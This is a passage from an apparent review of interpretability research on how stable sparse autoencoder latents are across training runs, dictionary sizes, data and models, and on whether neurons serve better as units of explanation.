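Lim and colleagues also tried to predict stability from a single run. The best predictor was crowding, the average similarity between a latent's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. More crowded latents were more stable, although the researchers had expected the opposite because a crowded region might leave more freedom to rotate the directions. Crowding alone predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.61 for how often a latent fires, and six statistics together reached 0.87.

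A latent in a crowded region might find a match simply because more latents are nearby, so Lim and colleagues compared when matched latents fired. The activations of stable latents and their matches had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for their second-best matches. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. The matched latents therefore detect the same thing. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions represent important concepts that every run learns latents for.

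### The effect of more training data

More training makes latents more stable, up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main set-up, the share of unstable latents fell early in training, then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. The share of stable latents was still rising, but increasingly slowly.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that matched the reference under the stricter matching rule rose from 2.2% to 16.9% to 28.9%. Scores on SAEBench changed much less and often in no consistent direction. One ReLU SAE scored 0.657 on RAVEL after 5 million tokens and 0.641 after 500 million, although its sparse probing score rose from 0.756 to 0.805. So a dictionary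 can do about as well on these tasks before most of its latents match those of the reference.

The matching rule makes a large difference. Even at 5 million tokens, encoder and decoder matching gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK latents. Ghosh and colleagues take this to mean that the smaller SAEs had already learned recognisable counterparts. But some of these partners had little in common. In one ReLU example with moderate similarity, a latent for medical terms was paired with one for mathematics and code.

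The SAEs may agree partly because they started from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matched latents have the same index number in both dictionaries (2782, for example). With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely if the two SAEs had started from different weights. The rise from 2.2% to 28.9% shows how close the smaller SAEs came to the reference, but it probably doesn't estimate how well independent runs would agree.

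### Archetypal SAEs and shared starting points

The same problem affects one of the main proposals for making SAEs more stable. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found that TopK SAEs trained on the vision model DINOv2 had an average similarity of only about 0.5 across runs. Their solution was to require each decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations:

D = WC

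In the practical version, the rows of C are the centres of clusters in the data. The weights in each row of W are non-negative and add to 1. A relaxed version lets each direction move a short distance from its weighted average, which improves reconstruction. The researchers reported much better stability with little downside.

Brzozowski and Chung attribute the improvement to the archetypal runs' shared starting point. Every run began with the same cluster centres as its decoder directions, so the dictionaries were identical before training, unlike those of ordinary SAEs. On Pythia-160M, the distance between two archetypal dictionaries (one minus the average similarity of nearest matches) stayed at zero throughout training. When Brzozowski and Chung gave each run a random start, the distance was still about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs.

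They also found that cosine similarity can exaggerate agreement when the activations have a large mean, because all the cluster centres then point partly in the direction of that mean. In Pythia-160M, the average similarity between different centres was 0.36, but it fell to almost zero once they subtracted the mean.

Using the same seed and data order every time would make ordinary SAEs perfectly repeatable. That would help people share labels for latents, but the agreement would not be evidence about the network. Brzozowski and Chung therefore recommend starting runs from different weights and tracking whether they become more similar.

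### Other ways to make dictionaries more stable

Nelson and colleagues designed identifiable SAEs to address the theoretical obstacles they had found. These SAEs allow negative activations, penalise overlap between latents that are likely to be active together, and can compute the code in several steps. On synthetic data, the full method raised the average similarity between dictionaries from 0.61 to 0.999 and the overlap between active latents from 11% to 99.7%.

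The gains carried over only partly to Pythia-160M. Allowing negative activations raised dictionary similarity from 0.81 to 0.87 and the overlap from 40% to 63%, but made reconstruction slightly worse. The full method had the best reconstruction but the worst stability, with a similarity of 0.80 and an overlap of 37%. It also scored 0.29 on spurious correlation removal, below the 0.38 of an ordinary TopK SAE.

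Wang and colleagues proposed ordered SAEs, which extend the Matryoshka design. They train the first latent, the first two, the first three and so on to reconstruct the activation, rather than just a handful of nested dictionaries. This gives each latent a definite place in the order. On Gemma-2-2B, the earliest latents were more stable than in Matryoshka SAEs, but the later latents and the dictionary as a whole were less stable. Training also takes more computation, and reconstruction was slightly worse.

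A simpler remedy is to penalise large weights. When Jedryszek and Crook did this with TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that passed the stricter matching rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also killed about 90% of the latents, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 at k = 40. The number of shared latents therefore rose only from at most about 330 to roughly 600. The baseline was also unusually unstable. Fewer than 10% of its latents had a decoder match above 0.7, while Lim and colleagues, using a smaller dictionary on the same layer of the same model, found 64% stable.

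Jedryszek and Crook also report that steering succeeded in 13.0% of tests with the penalty and 6.3% without it. The 13.0% excludes 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE, because they had no valid explanation. If those count as failures, the rate falls to 8.0% and most of the improvement disappears.

Pooling keeps the usual training method but combines latents from several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. It did slightly better on sparse probing and auto-interpretability, and slightly worse on the two SAEBench tests that ablate latents. The main drawback is having to train all the source SAEs, though a modest number was enough. Some of the chosen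 latents became less stable during the further training, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

### Stable errors and unstable features

Independent runs use the same data, loss function and SAE design, so they can share mistakes. Absorption is an obvious candidate because it lowers the loss, and training therefore favors it in every run. A latent for words that start with S could reappear in 95 runs and fail to fire on "short" in all of them.

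A simulation by Wang and colleagues gives some evidence that separate training runs can make the same errors. They trained ten ordinary SAEs on data with 100 known features. The SAEs' directions had an average similarity of 0.57 with each other, but only 0.48 with the true features. If each run's errors had been random and independent, the runs should have been closer to the true features than to each other. The ordered SAEs did show this pattern, with a similarity of 0.81 with the true features and 0.66 with each other.

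Choosing an SAE for its stability across training runs could make its latents worse. Selecting for stability favours a low L0, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs mix correlated features when L0 is too low. Different runs may well mix the same features, in which case the mixed latents would still look stable.

Low stability is also weak evidence against a latent. A rare feature has little influence on training, so some runs may miss it. A feature with several dimensions, like the circle of weekdays in GPT-2, may have no preferred axes, so different runs may represent it with different latents. Some of the jet latents without a close match could be parts of such a feature. Matching single latents can't settle this, so researchers would have to check whether groups of latents from different runs span the same subspace, and then ablate the whole subspace to see whether the network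 uses it.

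## Whether other dictionary sizes, other data and other units give the same features

Repeated runs keep the dictionary's size and training data fixed, but people who train SAEs choose both largely for convenience. A latent that appears in every run might still disappear from a dictionary twice as large or one trained on different text. Researchers have tested both possibilities, and some now doubt that SAE latents are the right units.

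### Splitting

Bricken and colleagues found a latent that fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three latents in its place, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. If every increase in size splits latents like this, no latent is basic, and how narrow each one is depends on the size of the dictionary.

A larger dictionary may also learn features that the smaller one missed, which would show that the smaller one was incomplete. This is a separate problem from splitting, which casts doubt on whether latents are atomic. Leask and colleagues developed a method for each.

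### Moving latents between dictionaries

The first method, stitching, adds the contribution of a latent from a large SAE to a small SAE's reconstruction. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the small SAE lacked, and it is called a novel latent. If the error rises, the small SAE already represented that information, and the stitched version counts it twice. This kind of latent is called a reconstruction latent, and it can replace similar latents in the small SAE.

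The researchers trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on layer 8 of GPT-2's residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Testing every combination of latents would have taken too long, so they sorted the latents in a larger SAE by their highest cosine similarity with any direction in a smaller one. They set the threshold at 0.7 because adding latents below it to the smaller SAE tended to reduce the error, while adding the others tended to increase it. For two public SAEs on Gemma-2-2B the threshold was 0.4, so the same similarity can predict different effects in different models.

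By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were novel compared with the smallest. Adding them all to the smallest dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%, about half the difference between the two SAEs. One novel latent fired on "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher when this latent was active than when it wasn't, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher.

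Variation between training runs probably explains little of this. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size, 94% of latents exceeded the 0.7 threshold. The result is good evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete, though it can't show that any large one is complete.

Replacing groups of similar latents with their counterparts from the larger SAE almost always lowered L0. The effect on reconstruction error is less clear, because the swaps reduced it on average according to the main text but generally increased it according to the appendix. Some latents in the larger SAE also resembled several latents in the smaller one, which could result from merging, as when "blue" and "square" become "blue square", but not from simple splitting.

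### Breaking latents into parts

The second method, a meta-SAE, looks for such mergers by training an SAE on another SAE's decoder directions instead of on activations. Each direction dⱼ becomes a sparse sum of meta-latent directions m₁, m₂ and so on:

dⱼ ≈ aⱼ₁m₁ + aⱼ₂m₂ + …

Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE, using about four meta-latents per direction. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. A latent for rugby broke down into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R.

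The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. If the directions had been random, four meta-latents could probably have explained well under 20%, so the latents do share components. But the other 45% is a large share, and the Android direction may have a large component that the meta-latents for phones, operating systems and California don't capture.

To check the decompositions, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. The four wrong options were random latents, so the description "sports" alone would usually be enough to pick out a latent for rugby. The test shows that the meta-latents are relevant to the latent, but it doesn't show that the list of them is accurate or complete.

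The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. Replacing the meta-latents with their closest matches from an ordinary SAE of similar size and retraining the encoder made the meta-SAE's reconstruction only slightly worse. Latents in small dictionaries are therefore reasonable building blocks for latents in large ones.

This decomposition is weaker evidence about the network itself. The SAE may have merged several features to lower L0, or the network may have a single Android feature whose direction overlaps with those of related things. A meta-SAE would break down the direction in either case. Even if Android is exactly a sum of other features, later layers might contain a computation that responds only to that combination, and explaining the network would then require treating Android as a unit. One could test this by replacing the Android direction with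 its decomposition and checking whether the model still makes the predictions that depend on Android in particular.

### Latents that persist

Peng and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion. Their theory of atomic features predicts that larger dictionaries keep the common features of smaller ones and add rarer ones. They tested this prediction on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which each turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on embeddings of 90 million texts. The number of active latents, k, was 32 for the smallest dictionaries and rose to 128 for the two largest.

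They matched latents one to one, with a minimum cosine similarity of 0.7, and called a latent persistent if it had a match in every larger dictionary. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% of the Gemini latents and 69% of the Nemotron latents were persistent. Common latents were more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts. The larger dictionaries also had about as many broad latents as the smaller ones, plus many more narrow ones. When they clustered the embeddings instead, using more clusters made all the clusters smaller.

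However, a threshold of 0.7 can't rule out merging. If "blue" and "square" are at right angles, a latent that combines them equally has a similarity of 0.707 with each, so a "blue" latent could be counted as persisting because it matches "blue square". Comparing when latents fire is a better check. If a third of blue things are square, the activity of the "blue" and "blue square" latents would have a correlation of only about 0.58. Peng and colleagues still found that 60% of the Gemini latents and 66% of the Nemotron latents persisted when they required a correlation of at least 0.7 between activations.

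### Different training data

If dictionaries reflect the network rather than the training text, they should also agree when the text changes. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the full collection and on four parts of it: the datasets built from Wikipedia, those not built from it, and two random groups of datasets. Between pairs of these SAEs, 26% to 59% of latents matched. Some pairs share training data because the full collection contains the parts, so the lower end of the range is probably a better estimate of agreement across different text.

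As a baseline, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Typically about 1% of these directions matched, and at most 15% did. They take this as evidence that similar data alone can't explain the SAEs' agreement. But this baseline is easy to beat, because a small change in the data can rotate principal components that account for similar amounts of variance. A more useful baseline would be the agreement between two SAEs trained on the same data from different seeds. If that agreement were 60%, changing the data would hardly matter at the top of the reported range but would more than halve agreement at the bottom.

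### The return of parent latents

The theory's most distinctive prediction is that a broad latent lost through splitting will return in a large enough dictionary. Peng and colleagues tested this with three labeled hierarchies: first letters of words, locations of cities, and classification of species. For every level of each hierarchy, they found the latent that best predicted the label. On average, F1 was highest at every level in dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

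The letter "a" gives a clear example. The table shows how often the best latent for "a" fired on texts with four longer prefixes.

| Dictionary size | k | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" replaced the general "a" latent in most cases of those prefixes, and their directions included part of the "a" direction. In the largest dictionary, the general latent worked again, and each longer prefix also had its own latent.

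But k also rose from 32 to 128, so the table doesn't show that the larger size brought the general latent back. When the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries the same k as the largest ones, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may mainly come from allowing too few active latents. This example is therefore better evidence about sparsity than about size.

Peng and colleagues call a latent that mixes several features a molecule. One latent in the Gemini dictionary with 4,096 latents fired on the word "transform", the *Transformers* films and electrical transformers. The largest dictionary had a separate latent for each. Peng and colleagues calculated which features each molecule mixes by treating the largest dictionary's latents as the true features, so this analysis can't show that those latents don't also mix several features.

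### How far the results conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from asking different questions. Leask and colleagues asked how many latents in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one, while Peng and colleagues asked how many in a smaller one survived in all the larger ones. If 70% of 4,096 latents survive in a dictionary of 131,072, they make up about 2% of the larger dictionary. The other 98% can be new, so most of a small dictionary's latents can survive even when it lacks most of the latents in the larger one.

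The papers disagree about atomicity, but their SAEs were very different. All of Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs had an L0 between 35 and 44, so making the dictionary 128 times larger hardly changed how many latents could describe a token. They also used a penalty on activity, which favors merging features at any dictionary size. Peng and colleagues' account predicts that such SAEs contain "molecules", latents that combine several features, and that a meta-SAE would find them.

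Peng and colleagues' own dictionaries show a similar pattern. Among the Gemini latents for prefixes beginning with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 in the dictionary with 32,768 latents (k = 64) to 0.008 in the one with 131,072 (k = 128). One would expect this drop if the smaller dictionary's latents shared an "a" component and the larger one's did not.

The models differ too. An embedding summarises a whole text, while GPT-2's residual stream has a vector for every token and must support computation in later layers. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions on residual streams next. Another useful test would be to train a meta-SAE on their largest dictionary. If it explained little more of the variance than it would for random directions, there would be much better evidence that their latents are atomic than there is for GPT-2's.

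### The same features in different models

Finding the same features in two language models would rule out explanations that depend on the peculiarities of one network. Peng and colleagues compared when latents fired, because decoder directions can't be compared between Gemini's 3,072-dimensional embeddings and Nemotron's 4,096-dimensional ones. In the two largest dictionaries, about 11,000 latents (roughly 8% of each dictionary) had a match with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (roughly 21%) had one with a correlation of at least 0.5. The shared latents included ones for mechanical bearings, comments in source code, trade tariffs and the plant genus milkvetch.

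The researchers suggest that different models may represent the same features in different directions, and that larger models learn more of these shared features. The matches fit that idea, but they also fit a simpler explanation, which is that both SAEs learned from the same texts and a topic such as trade tariffs has a recognisable vocabulary that almost any summary of a text will preserve. Running the same comparison on untrained models would show how many matches come from the text alone.

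Matches across models also can't show that either model uses the features. They are better evidence of coherence, since a latent that fires on an arbitrary mixture of topics in one model is unlikely to have a close match in another. Most latents in both dictionaries had no match even at 0.5. Some of those could be real features that only one model has, and others could be features that the two SAEs split differently.

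### Curves and other shapes

Single directions may be the wrong units for describing some features. If GPT-2's later layers use a token's position on the circle of weekdays, the natural unit is the whole circle, and latents that each cover part of it are only pieces of the feature, whatever the dictionary's size.

Peng and colleagues reply that a curve can also come from ordinary features that tend to be active together. Suppose each day of the week had its own direction, at right angles to the others, and "around Tuesday" activated the Tuesday direction strongly and the Monday and Wednesday directions weakly. The activations would form a loop even though the network had seven separate features. In their dictionaries, small sets of latents reproduced curved shapes for dates and for web colour codes. The colour latents also fired on colour words and images, so they weren't simply detecting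 the characters in the codes.

The shape of the activations therefore doesn't settle the question, but an intervention might. For example, one could move an activation gradually around the circle while the model computes what day comes two days later. If the answer changed correctly at every step, even between the positions of named days, that would suggest later layers use the circle. If the answer depended only on how much of each weekday's direction was present, separate features would be the better description.

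An SAE has two underlying assumptions, that a stronger activation means more of the same feature and that contributions add up. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives counterexamples to both. Hewitt trained a single steering vector that steers a model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered toward their own task, but their sum steered toward an unrelated one.

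The vectors show that the network can respond this way, but Hewitt trained them to produce that response, so the directions in the network's ordinary activations may not produce it. Even so, they give another reason to test latents at several strengths and in combination.

### Neurons as units

Researchers who study neurons don't have to choose a dictionary size. A trained network has a fixed set of neurons and applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. But the network's size can affect how specific its neurons are. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1, an image model, across a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller versions, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger versions had neurons for particular cars. This resembles feature splitting, except that the level of detail depended on the network rather than on a researcher's choice of dictionary size.

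Cammarata argues that poor architecture made the original InceptionV1 look confusing. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after later improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found instead that neurons explained AlexNet less completely and less understandably than principal components did. AlexNet is also an old image model, so both findings could be right.

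Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself". These are clearly connected, but a determined reader can connect almost any two things. A blinded test would help, in which judges see real neurons alongside artificial ones made by joining two unrelated neurons. If judges also found one job for the artificial ones, the 90% figure would mean little.

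*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more formal tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero increased the loss by only 2.9%. Using descriptions of neurons written by AI agents, a judge distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That comparison is easy, because a vague description is often enough to rule out random text.

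Another of their tests is more convincing because it checks each description against the network's output, not just against the text. Few SAE studies have done this. A model used the description to simulate the neuron's activity token by token, and the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. This result applies only where the neuron fires strongly.

The 92.2% figure is less impressive than it looks because, as inneratom-ai points out, it excludes a group of neurons that runs on every token and that Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With that group counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, although 12% would have been enough if the selection had included that group. The Gemma 3 models, which have no experts, need a larger share for the same rise in loss, from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% (about 286,000 neurons per token) in the largest.

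Sorting tokens among experts may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they did with the model's own sorting. The same may not hold for the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

### What neurons add to the output

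Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. To read these vectors, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into the concepts they represent. The lens uses the effect that small changes at one layer have on later layers, averaged over many token positions. Some positions give very noisy results that distort the average (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*), so the lens could misread some neurons.

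The finding is that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time. The "John" neuron is consistent with this because it adds only one concept each time, but someone who labelled it by the texts that activate it would still call it polysemantic. So this result doesn't contradict earlier findings that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, but it suggests that those findings mattered less than people thought.

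Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. A full explanation of one fact may therefore be long even if each part is readable.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on practical tasks without any extra training, choosing them by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did.

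### Choosing between units

A fair comparison would use neurons and latents to describe the same computation, allow the same loss in accuracy, and count how many units each description needs. Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons do as well as SAEs on sparsity. The 286,000 neurons per token in the largest Gemma 3 model can't be compared directly with the 100 or so latents in a typical SAE, because the neurons cover every layer and the SAE covers only one. Replacing every layer at once with SAE reconstructions would also do much more damage than replacing one.

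Sparsity alone shouldn't decide which units are better, since a single "blue square" latent is sparser than separate latents for colour and shape. The better units would also have short descriptions that predict the effects of changing them, including in new combinations. If descriptions of neurons predicted these effects as well as descriptions of latents, neurons would be preferable, because they don't depend on training a second network.

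The answer may differ between parts of a network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that models compress many features into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, because the residual stream needs compression more and compressing features everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, researchers could study MLPs one neuron at a time but would still need something like an SAE for the residual stream, which has no neurons to inspect. Many of the dictionaries tested so far, including all of Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs, come from the residual stream, so evidence against superposition in MLP neurons doesn't make those dictionaries unnecessary or show whether they are right.
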